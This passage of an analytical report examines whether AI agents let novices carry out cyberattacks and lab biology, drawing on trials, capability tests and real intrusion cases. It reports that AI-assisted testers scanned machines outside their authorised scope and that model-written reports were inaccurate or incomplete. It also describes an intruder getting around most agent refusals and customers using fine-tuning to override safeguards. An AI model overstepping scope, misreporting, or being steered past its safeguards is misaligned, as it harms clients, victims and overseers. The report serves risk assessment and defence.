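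Providers can also look for the training examples that make a model less safe. Reddy and colleagues calculate how each example would change a model's parameters and compare this with the change that openly unsafe answers would cause. They scored 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight processors and removed the riskiest 20 percent. When they trained models on the rest, the success rate of attacks fell by up to 22 percent, and the models kept most of their abilities or improved. *DataShield*, which scores examples differently, reports that some models were still much less safe than before fine-tuning even after the researchers removed the riskiest fifth.

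Losing a fifth of the data may not matter to a developer with almost a million examples, but it matters more to a customer with 200, since each example adds more when there are few. The method can also miss harmful data. Training on programs with hidden security flaws can make a model misbehave far beyond programming. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the method could distinguish such programs from similar secure ones. Given one of each, it ranked the flawed program as riskier 87 percent of the time for one model but only 60 percent for another, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

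### Hosted models and open weights

The provider of a hosted service keeps control of the model, so it can examine a customer's data, preserve the model's refusals during training and test the result before the customer uses it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) add in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the provider can then monitor use and limit dangerous abilities to vetted users. With open weights, a misuser can skip all of these steps, so only the safeguards inside the model remain. Filtering the pretraining data is the most promising of those safeguards, though Bengio and colleagues caution that it may also remove beneficial abilities.

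Hosted fine-tuning is not reliably safe either. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used it to override a model's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues cite work on disguising harmful training data to get past a provider's checks. The subject of the data also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Tian and colleagues found that harmful examples unrelated to programming could weaken a model's refusals to write malicious code.

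The hosted service also has drawbacks for honest customers. They have to send their data to another company, which may be impossible for a hospital with confidential records, and they need that company to allow their project. An automated check may flag a security firm that trains a model to recognise attacks. Open weights avoid both problems, so restricting them would hurt some of the users with the best reasons to fine-tune.

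A provider that hosts its model can correct mistakes after release. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from a single site, according to Casper and colleagues.

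## Trials of whether AI lets novices carry out cyberattacks

The danger of a model that never refuses is limited by how much it can help, which depends partly on the user's skill. An experienced hacker may learn little from a chatbot, while a beginner may not know how to use its answers. To measure this, researchers have to compare how well people of different skill levels do with and without AI.

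*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports Meta's test of whether its model Llama 3 405B helped 62 employees with hacking challenges. Half were experts in breaking into systems and half were technical staff without that expertise. They spent an hour on challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with both the search engine and the model. Because everyone worked without the model first, practice could have inflated its measured benefit, or tiredness could have reduced it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by giving AI to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with the rest.

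### The RAND trial

RAND, an American research institute, ran a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half with access to AI and half without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

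The trial focused on people less skilled than expert hackers. It compared novices with more technical participants, some with a background in cybersecurity. Both groups worked on three attack chains, each a series of tasks that made up a complete attack on a practice system. The tasks covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

In general, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain, at any skill level. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

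A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without. If 38 percent of those with AI and 20 percent of those without it completed the easiest chain, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain would run from about −2 to 38 points, so the true gain could be nothing or twice the estimate. The gap of 13 points between novices and technical participants is even less certain, since it combines the errors of two estimates. The harder chains give firmer evidence, because the trial would have detected an effect if AI had enabled most people to finish them.

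Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as distinct from "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout. They think AI gave beginners a mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Discouragement stops people who might have managed the rest, much as having to carry a helmet deterred motorcycle thieves. The researchers therefore advise companies to prepare for attackers who give up less easily.

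Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither speedup was statistically significant. These figures may understate the time saved because they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish, their slower times would lower the average speed of the group with AI.

Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at some point, and a fifth of the group, about 16 people, had a refusal and needed three or more follow-up messages. Refusals made participants less efficient, so the trial measured the uplift from models with working safeguards. Someone using an equally capable open-weight model that no longer refuses might have got further.

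### The re-test with agents

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, but AI available in April had already made its result out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs, and reported the results on 25 June in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Claude Code used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6.

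| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Chatbots from 2025 | Agent available in April 2026 |
| Who carried out the attack | The participant | The agent |
| Time | Eight hours available | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agent solved them all |

Using the AI for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and a person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

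No novices took part in the re-test, so it measured what the agent could do, not how much it improved people's results. The researchers also knew that the challenges could be solved, whereas a beginner might conclude after an hour that the task was impossible. But the agent needed so little from its user that most people who could start it could probably have got similar results. For these challenges, the main obstacle was no longer carrying out the attack but installing Claude Code, which Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge may still daunt some non-technical people, though a chatbot can help with that.

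In at least one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Starting afresh each time would have cost more, but even three times the actual cost would be under $60.

Tests by the security company Forescout also found a large improvement in AI models between 2025 and 2026. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, 55 percent of the models tested in 2025 failed basic tasks in finding software flaws, and 93 percent failed to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. In 2026 every model completed the flaw-finding tasks, and half produced a simple exploit on their own. Two models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also produced a more complex exploit.

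### Advice and action

A novice using a chatbot in a hacking challenge must still enter the commands, notice when something goes wrong, describe the problem to the chatbot and judge whether its next suggestion makes sense. The novice can fail at any of these steps, even if every answer is correct. An agent can run the commands, read the results and try something else without waiting for the user.

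*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes the same change in capture-the-flag contests, where players solve security challenges to find hidden pieces of text. At first, players pasted a challenge into a chatbot, and the program it wrote worked only for basic challenges. Later systems could operate the necessary tools themselves and recover from a wrong first guess.

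Being able to recover from errors makes an agent much more likely to complete an attack with many steps. If an attack has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. With six steps and a 70 percent chance at each, that is 12 percent. An agent that can try each step up to three times passes it with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 percent, and completes all six with probability 85 percent, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. In practice the gain would be smaller, because an agent that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake three times.

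The calculation also helps explain why AI's help with onboarding added so little to completed attacks. If AI doubles the share of novices who pass the first step and changes nothing else, it also doubles the share who finish. If only 1 percent would have finished without AI, doubling that share adds one person in a hundred, which a trial of 157 people could not detect.

Until recently, agents were bad at recovering from errors. The February 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, covered in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors without human help. RAND's re-test used models available two months later. Its challenges were short enough for an agent to solve in an hour, so the results don't contradict the report's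 conclusion about longer operations.

The re-test compared a newer model acting as an agent with older models used as chatbots, so it cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act. Both reduce the skill a user needs. Sperisen and colleagues note that Claude Code can write and run the malicious code that "script kiddies" used to have to get from others, and can do so on request. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the "Goldilocks zone" for attacks like these now includes people who can do little more than install an agent.

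### Models from the second half of 2026

There seems to be no published trial in which novices attempt attacks with the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers have mostly tested these models on their own. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company reports challenges on real software and hardware, with no flaws planted for the model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol:

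| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

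Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But a set-up error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that would apply to ordinary users, so a novice with the public version shouldn't expect the same result. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thought the findings serious enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now.

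If an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack without help, a trial with novices would mostly measure whether they can obtain the agent, get past its safeguards and leave it running. These abilities are still worth measuring because they may be the main things an attacker needs.

### Newcomers and experts

Skill-levelling means that a tool helps less skilled people more than experts, so the gap between them narrows. This is expected when an agent can do a whole task alone. Someone who would have succeeded 10 percent of the time can rise to the agent's level, while an expert who is already better than the agent may only save time. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the gains of 18 and 5 points may be an example, though the evidence from their trial is weak.

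Competition results suggest that people with intermediate skills may gain the most from AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and contests, found that teams using AI had the greatest advantage on medium-difficulty tasks, where they did 3.89 times as well as teams without it. Among the top 5 percent of teams, the advantage in solving tasks fell to 1.69 times. The company warns that entry-level users may lack the knowledge to direct AI or check its output. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. However, the elite teams using AI with a human in the loop worked three to four times faster.

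The narrowing at the top is partly a ceiling effect, because a team that can already solve 80 percent of the tasks can improve by a factor of at most 1.25, however good its AI is. The teams that used AI may also have differed from the others in skill or effort, because this was a contest and not a randomised trial. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, covered the result in August, before the AI Security Institute published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best human team's lead may already be out of date.

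AI seems to make it easier for beginners to start learning hacking for lawful purposes. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a computer science student with no hacking experience who used an AI agent for almost a year. They compared her work on five challenges from Austria's national competition with that of 29 people who had attempted the same challenges. The agent gave her an overview of the task and a structure for approaching it, and she explored many strategies while spending little time on each. But this is one case, the student was one of the authors, and she had about six years of experience operating computer systems, much more than many beginners would have.

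*Skill or Shortcut*, from the university research institute CyLab, provides larger-scale evidence from the logs of its competition platform. Since 2023, people appear to have been solving challenges faster, and more appear to be attempting kinds of challenges in which few novices used to succeed. However, a faster solution may mean that someone learned more quickly or that an AI agent did the work.

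This difference matters much more to a student, who hopes to understand how an attack works, than to a criminal, who only needs it to succeed. Schachner and Wachter cite a study of programmers in which using AI for a task that required a new skill reduced how much they learned and saved only a little time. AI can therefore make students and criminals equally productive while reducing how much the students learn.

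AI makes skilled people harder to identify. Employers use capture-the-flag contests to find recruits, but Macaulay and colleagues argue that a good score no longer proves ability. Before one university contest for beginners, the organisers said that language models weren't much help. After the contest, an agent the researchers had built solved 20 of its challenges in under ten minutes. In another contest, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. The other three involved a file too large for the AI tools, a game on a physical console and persuading the organisers in person.

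### Professional testers

Penetration testers are paid to break into an organisation's systems, with its permission, and report the weaknesses they find. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people and paired them by experience of this work. In each pair, one person, chosen at random, used Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other worked without any language model. Everyone had eight hours to examine an identical practice network.

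Participants with AI made more valid findings and covered more of the network than those without it. More of them also found weaknesses in internal parts of the network that could not be reached directly from outside. However, the highest individual score went to a participant without AI.

The researchers also let the agent work alone for the same length of time, and it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. This seems to conflict with RAND's re-test, but RAND's challenges had a defined goal, while Yu and colleagues' testers had to decide what was worth investigating. The choice of model probably mattered too, since GPT-6.2 Astra got through a network that had no planted route, without human help. Yu and colleagues describe only one autonomous run, which is too few to estimate how often the agent would fail. With a weaker agent, a user's own skill can still determine whether an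 attack is partial or complete.

Testers who used AI also attacked or scanned machines outside the authorised part of the network far more often. This is a bigger problem for professionals, who may break a contract or the law by doing so, than for intruders, who have no authorised area to stay inside. Yu and colleagues also found that reports written by the model could be inaccurate or incomplete, which again matters more to professionals because their clients pay for reliable reports and criminals don't need them.

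This may be why professionals are reluctant to hand over the whole job. In a separate survey of 167 people with experience of penetration testing, 85 percent said they would keep a human involved even if AI were able to work alone. Professionals therefore spend some of the time an agent saves them on supervising it and checking its findings, while a criminal can skip much of that work.

AI models' refusals of defenders' requests add to the imbalance. Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because its safeguards did not often interrupt authorised testing. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates, so OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. Students and small firms' sole technicians may find it harder to qualify.

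In several of these studies, AI helps newcomers more than experts, but the help is more useful to malicious newcomers than to legitimate ones. A beginner who wants to attack someone can use the agent's result directly, while one who wants a career in security still has to learn the subject, and one who wants to protect a company has to fix the weaknesses the agent finds.

### Targets that don't fight back

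The practice systems in RAND's challenges were passive, and no security team was watching the AI Security Institute's hardest range. In a real company, staff or monitoring software might notice an intrusion, disconnect a machine and close the route the attacker used. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests now need active defenders, although such tests are much more expensive to arrange and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

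Active defenders would weaken one of an agent's main advantages, its ability to retry, because each failed attempt gives them another chance to notice the attack. In the six-step example, an agent that could try each step three times had an 85 percent chance of success. If defenders detected half of all failed attempts and stopped the attack each time, its chance would fall to about 31 percent, still above the 12 percent for an attacker who gets only one attempt at each step. The agent could also attack another company, and at $20 or $50 per company, many people could afford to try several.

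Participants in these studies also had permission to attack and no reason to fear arrest. Fear of prison would stop some real beginners from starting, while others would persist for weeks because they want money or revenge. RAND's trial could not capture that persistence because its participants had only eight hours. Fear of prison makes the real threat from beginners smaller than the results suggest and persistence makes it larger, but neither RAND study measured the size of these effects.

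An agent can lower the skill needed to break in without lowering the skill needed to avoid getting caught. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an inexperienced intruder who had agents breach 14 companies but left serious security gaps in his own operation.

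## Real attacks by low-skilled hackers, and what defenders gained

Trials and tests measure whether someone can break into a practice system. A criminal also has to choose victims, avoid arrest and turn stolen data into money. In 2026, several intruders accidentally left records of their work where researchers could read them. These records give a rough idea of how far people with limited skill now get, but part of what they show is not new, because beginners were breaking into companies long before AI agents could help them.

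### Buying skill before AI agents

For decades, intruders have been able to download exploits they couldn't write themselves. Security researchers publish working exploits partly so that defenders can test their systems for vulnerabilities, but criminals can run the same code.

Attackers seem to exploit published flaws quickly. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, attacks using these flaws rose by up to 100,000 times. This was the effect of disclosing a flaw, with or without exploit code. More attacks don't necessarily mean more victims, since defenders often get a patch at about the same time. But attackers can use a published flaw at once, while a patch protects only the people who install it.

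Criminals can also rent the tools they lack. In *Acting in Self-Defense*, Williams describes how this works for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A core group maintains the software, the payment system and a website for publishing stolen data. "Affiliates" break into companies, negotiate with them, and typically keep 70 percent of the ransom. Williams says starting a cybercriminal business often costs under $500, but gives no source.

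If that is roughly right, money was not much of an obstacle even before AI agents. Unreliable sellers were a bigger one. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, point out that a criminal who buys each part of an attack from a different seller needs every part to work. If there are three parts and each independently works 80 percent of the time, all three will work only about half the time. Garg and Dev expected AI to let criminals do more of the work themselves, which would draw in new criminals and let existing gangs commit more kinds of crime.

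Affiliates also still had to carry out the break-in, or pay someone else for access. This is the part that agents can now do.

### Six hundred firewalls

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. According to Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the intruder got in through login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step, rather than by exploiting a flaw in the firewalls.

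The intruder used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write software and suggest what to do inside a victim's network. AWS thinks such a large and varied set of custom programs would normally indicate a well-resourced team. But trying common passwords on many machines is an old technique, so AI probably contributed less to the 600 break-ins than to what the intruder did afterwards. At several organisations, the intruder copied the complete database of employees' login details.

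The intruder could run standard tools but still could not repair an exploit that didn't work or adapt it to an unusual network. In their own notes, they recorded repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed patches or closed unnecessary connections. When they met stronger defences, they moved on to easier victims.

Amazon's investigators learned this because the intruder had stored plans, programs and victims' details on a publicly accessible server. Amazon sells security products and recommends several of them in the report, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious. But its main advice is to use strong passwords and a second login step, which customers can do without buying anything from Amazon. The figure of 600 counts devices, and some organisations owned several.

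### A hundred companies for $5,000

A campaign that began on 25 September needed even less work from the person behind it. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker gave AI agents instructions of fewer than 100 characters. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and had succeeded at over 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The AI processing cost an estimated $5,000, or about $50 per successful break-in.

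The agents did nearly all of the technical work. At one large company, they found no weakness in the main application, so they searched for related systems and eventually broke into one. Snorre Fagerland, the researcher who discovered the campaign, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff".

It is less clear how skilled the hacker was. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), the same researcher, Snorre Fagerland, describes how the operation fed targets to its agents largely automatically, which suggests some technical ability. Yet it left 14 control panels open to anyone who found them. The case therefore shows little about beginners, but it is good evidence that one person can now attack a great many companies with little effort.

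Fagerland works for NorForge, which sells AI security and benefits from alarming findings, but Reuters independently checked the hacker's activity and identified the victims. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support information. Two smaller businesses also confirmed break-ins. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker had taken in total. The count of more than 100 breached companies may therefore include many break-ins that did little damage.

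### An amateur with stolen agents

The inexperienced intruder who breached 14 companies left the most detailed record. He copied his AI agents onto a server he had broken into, and the server's owner downloaded everything and gave it to a group of malware analysts. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recovered sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

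The attacker's instructions were often as vague as "recon this", according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The agents identified weaknesses, wrote exploits and collected data. He was using a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer, so he hadn't set it up himself.

He was also careless about hiding his identity. He asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude.

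The agents' safeguards blocked him only ten times, and he got around most of these blocks. His requests looked much like those of professional testers with permission to attack. OALABS Research opposes stricter refusals. Its analysts also ran into refusals while building a program to read the logs, and they have an interest in less restricted models, but they are right that a criminal can switch to one.

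The intruder used models at least a generation behind the best available, so his case may not show how well current safeguards work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and reports no malicious hacking with its more strongly protected Fable and Mythos models. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and it has a commercial reason to show that its safeguards work.

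In all three campaigns, researchers learned what had happened because the intruder had exposed the evidence. This sample leaves out more careful criminals, so it probably exaggerates how careless AI-assisted intruders are, and it can't show how many there are. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) covers a larger collection of accidentally exposed logs that the security company Cisco studied, and reports that hackers of all skill levels were using AI. AI therefore also improves the results of people who could already attack (the performance effect).

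### More flaws found and more patches to install

Defenders have gained most visibly in finding software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of them in widely used browsers and operating systems, according to OODA Loop's *Amateur hacker used Claude and OpenAI agents to hack 14 companies*. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 flaws in November, up from about 60 a year earlier.

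In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a large enough increase in discoveries favours defenders. But the number of flaws fixed doesn't show how many remain or how many customers have installed the fixes.

Publishing a patch can even help attackers for a while. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that hackers now use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. Attackers were already getting faster before they had capable agents. Mandiant, Google's security business, estimated that they took an average of five days to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2023, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019.

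Defenders therefore have to install patches quickly, which can itself cause failures. In The Straits Times, Yuval Itzchakov, an executive at a security company, says organisations install emergency patches in essential systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change components that many other programs depend on, so a mistake can stop all those programs from working.

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others within about a week. The US National Security Agency also lost an internal network for classified information. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the network failed because some systems did not restart properly after patching. The patches followed the AI-assisted discovery of serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. The agency itself mentioned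 only routine maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and several of the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Only the National Security Agency's outage therefore has a reported link to flaws found with AI.

Organisations could reduce this strain by patching the most dangerous flaws first, although nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 and knew of real attacks on 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 percent. If Microsoft's flaws were typical, attackers would use only about 16 of the 1,200 from November.

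Experts disagree about which side AI helps more. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Reuters that AI is a more "valuable friend" to defenders and helps companies find ten times as many flaws. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. The two statements are compatible, because Neuberger's figure is about finding flaws and Cappos is talking about fixing or exploiting them once they are found. Neuberger has more of a financial interest than Cappos, since she now works for a firm that invests in technology companies.

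The number of successful attacks would measure the balance better than the number of patches. Euronews' *Norway says 'successful' cyberattacks have tripled in last six months* (2026) suggests that Norwegian defenders were losing ground by October. But six months of figures from one country can't show that AI was responsible, and some of the increase could come from better detection.

### Why small organisations stay soft targets

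The owners of the 600 firewalls were vulnerable because of weak passwords, so finding more software flaws would not have protected them. They needed somebody to change a few settings. AI can explain how, but only to someone who thinks to ask, and a small business may have nobody responsible for its firewall.

The online shops were in a different position, because AI agents could have found their weaknesses before the hacker did. Fagerland came across many apparently legitimate security tests running on Cairn, the same program the hacker used. But a shop owner who runs such a test also has to understand the results, fix the site without breaking it and repeat the test whenever the site changes. A large retailer can pay a team to do this, but even large organisations are finding it hard to keep up. The Straits Times quotes a source at a major bank that was rushing to deal with a wave of patches.

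Small organisations also used to benefit from not being worth an attacker's time. Suppose a skilled intruder's time is worth $20 an hour. At 23 hours per break-in, a shop would have to be worth at least $460 to the intruder, even if every attempt succeeded. With agents, the average cost is about $50, including failed attempts, so a shop worth $200 to a thief is now profitable to attack when it wasn't before. According to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, NorForge similarly considers smaller online shops financially viable targets for the first time.

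Some attackers use AI without paying for it. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month using access keys stolen from its customers. The campaign still required compute, but the hacker didn't have to provide it.

Because low-skilled intruders prefer easy victims, an organisation can protect itself by improving its defences. The benefit to organisations as a whole is smaller, because intruders can move on to other targets. The intruder in the Amazon case gave up on some victims but continued committing crimes, much like the British car thieves who turned to older cars without steering locks. A firewall maker can avoid some of this displacement by requiring a second login step on every device, which also protects customers who have never heard of the problem.

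Garg and Dev predicted that AI would narrow the gap between attackers and defenders. They reasoned that attackers usually have the advantage because they need only one mistake by one employee, so extra help should be worth less to them than to defenders. They expected AI to help attackers more in organisations where an intruder has to get past several separate checks, because defenders start with the advantage there. This hypothesis has no measurements behind it and assumes that both sides adopt AI. The Amazon case fits their point about separate checks, since well-protected networks stopped an intruder who had plenty of AI assistance. But it gives little reason to expect a narrower gap for organisations that don't use the new defences.

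Skilled attackers can also get past good defences through repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until it went undetected. A new detection rule used to force such groups into slow, expensive work. Now defenders may have to write rules faster than agents can get around them.

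### Money and the fear of arrest

If lack of skill was never the main limit on cybercrime, making skill easier to acquire should not increase it much. An intruder still has to sell the stolen data, extort the victim or move money without getting caught. Attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, which seems to support this view, since they evidently had plenty of other ways in. But they may have ignored the other flaws because they lacked the time to exploit them, and agents remove that limit.

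The known financial results are more informative. The table adds two criminal operations to the three campaigns. Reuters mentions one, a series of break-ins that the security company Gambit documented in September. Anthropic describes the other, carried out by hackers it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group already known for large data thefts and extortion.

| Operation | What the intruders got from it |
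|---|---|
| 600 firewalls | Login details and attempts to reach backup systems, often a step before ransomware |
| More than 100 companies' sites | Access for possible later theft |
| Amateur's 14 companies | Stolen data, with no sign of income |
| Gambit's case, 25 companies | At least 600,000 payment card records |
| Suspected ShinyHunters members | Data for ransom demands and a shop selling stolen card details |

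None of the first three campaigns has a confirmed profit. The suspected ShinyHunters members already had a method of extortion and somewhere to sell card details. This supports the view that making money from an attack becomes the bottleneck once agents supply the skill, as do the amateur's logs. Claude estimated the value of his stolen data and eventually listed ways to profit from it, but Help Net Security reports no evidence that any of them worked. Most of the agents' refusals also came when attackers were trying to make money.

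The bottleneck may not last, because criminals can pay for the help they need. An amateur who can now break into companies could join a ransomware group and give up 30 percent of the proceeds in return for its payment system and experience of extortion. Agents would then complement crime as a service by providing the access that it turns into money.

Attacks also harm victims when the criminal makes no money. A company still has to investigate the break-in, replace its passwords and perhaps rebuild its systems. The criminal's profit is therefore a poor guide to h, the harm to victims in the break-even rule. Some attackers don't want money. The political hacker with the stolen keys took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including information on people's political opinions.

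Fear of arrest did not stop any of the intruders in the three campaigns, and their carelessness suggests that they either felt safe or didn't understand the risk. These cases are weak evidence about deterrence in general, because they don't include people who were too afraid to start. The ability to hide may matter more as break-ins get easier. Someone who gives an agent his CV is easy to identify, but when victims are spread across 55 countries, as in the Amazon case, it may be hard to get any one police force to take on the investigation.

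## Trials of whether AI lets novices do laboratory biology

An AI agent can break into a company because every step of the attack happens on a computer. Laboratory biology also requires someone to measure liquids, keep cells alive and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. AI makes it much easier for a novice to find out how to do this work, but the novice may still be unable to do it.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

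Tacit knowledge is know-how that people struggle to put into words. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes several kinds. Some is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Some is muscle memory, and some is spread across a team whose members each know part of a procedure. AI can pass on judgement it has learned from enough written examples. It can also describe a hand movement, but the user still has to practise it.

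Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think people overrate laboratory skill as a barrier. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. They put learning to run a long procedure without mistakes at weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure at years. Basic skill is not rare, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

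If they are right, lack of basic skill can't be the main reason biological attacks are so rare, and teaching it to more people might add little danger. But a degree takes years of steady work, which Amodei's "disturbed loner" probably wouldn't finish. People who gain the skill through AI could therefore be more dangerous on average than those who already have it.

### The Active Site trial

Between June and August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and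 Google as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instructions and nobody to ask for help. The researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so safeguards interfered less than in RAND's cyberattack trial. Participants attempted five tasks, three of which made up the core of the work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

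| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76 percent of the time (P = 0.759).

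The AI group had higher completion rates than the group without AI on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent with AI and 63 percent without it completed this task, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked.

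Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool, which is hard to convey in text.

### What the trial could have missed

The researchers planned for far more successes than they got. They assumed that 18.8 percent of people without AI and 40.4 percent of people with it would complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. So few people completed the tasks that two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

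Suppose that AI really doubles the completion rate, from p₁ = 6.6 percent to p₂ = 13.2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, a trial needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

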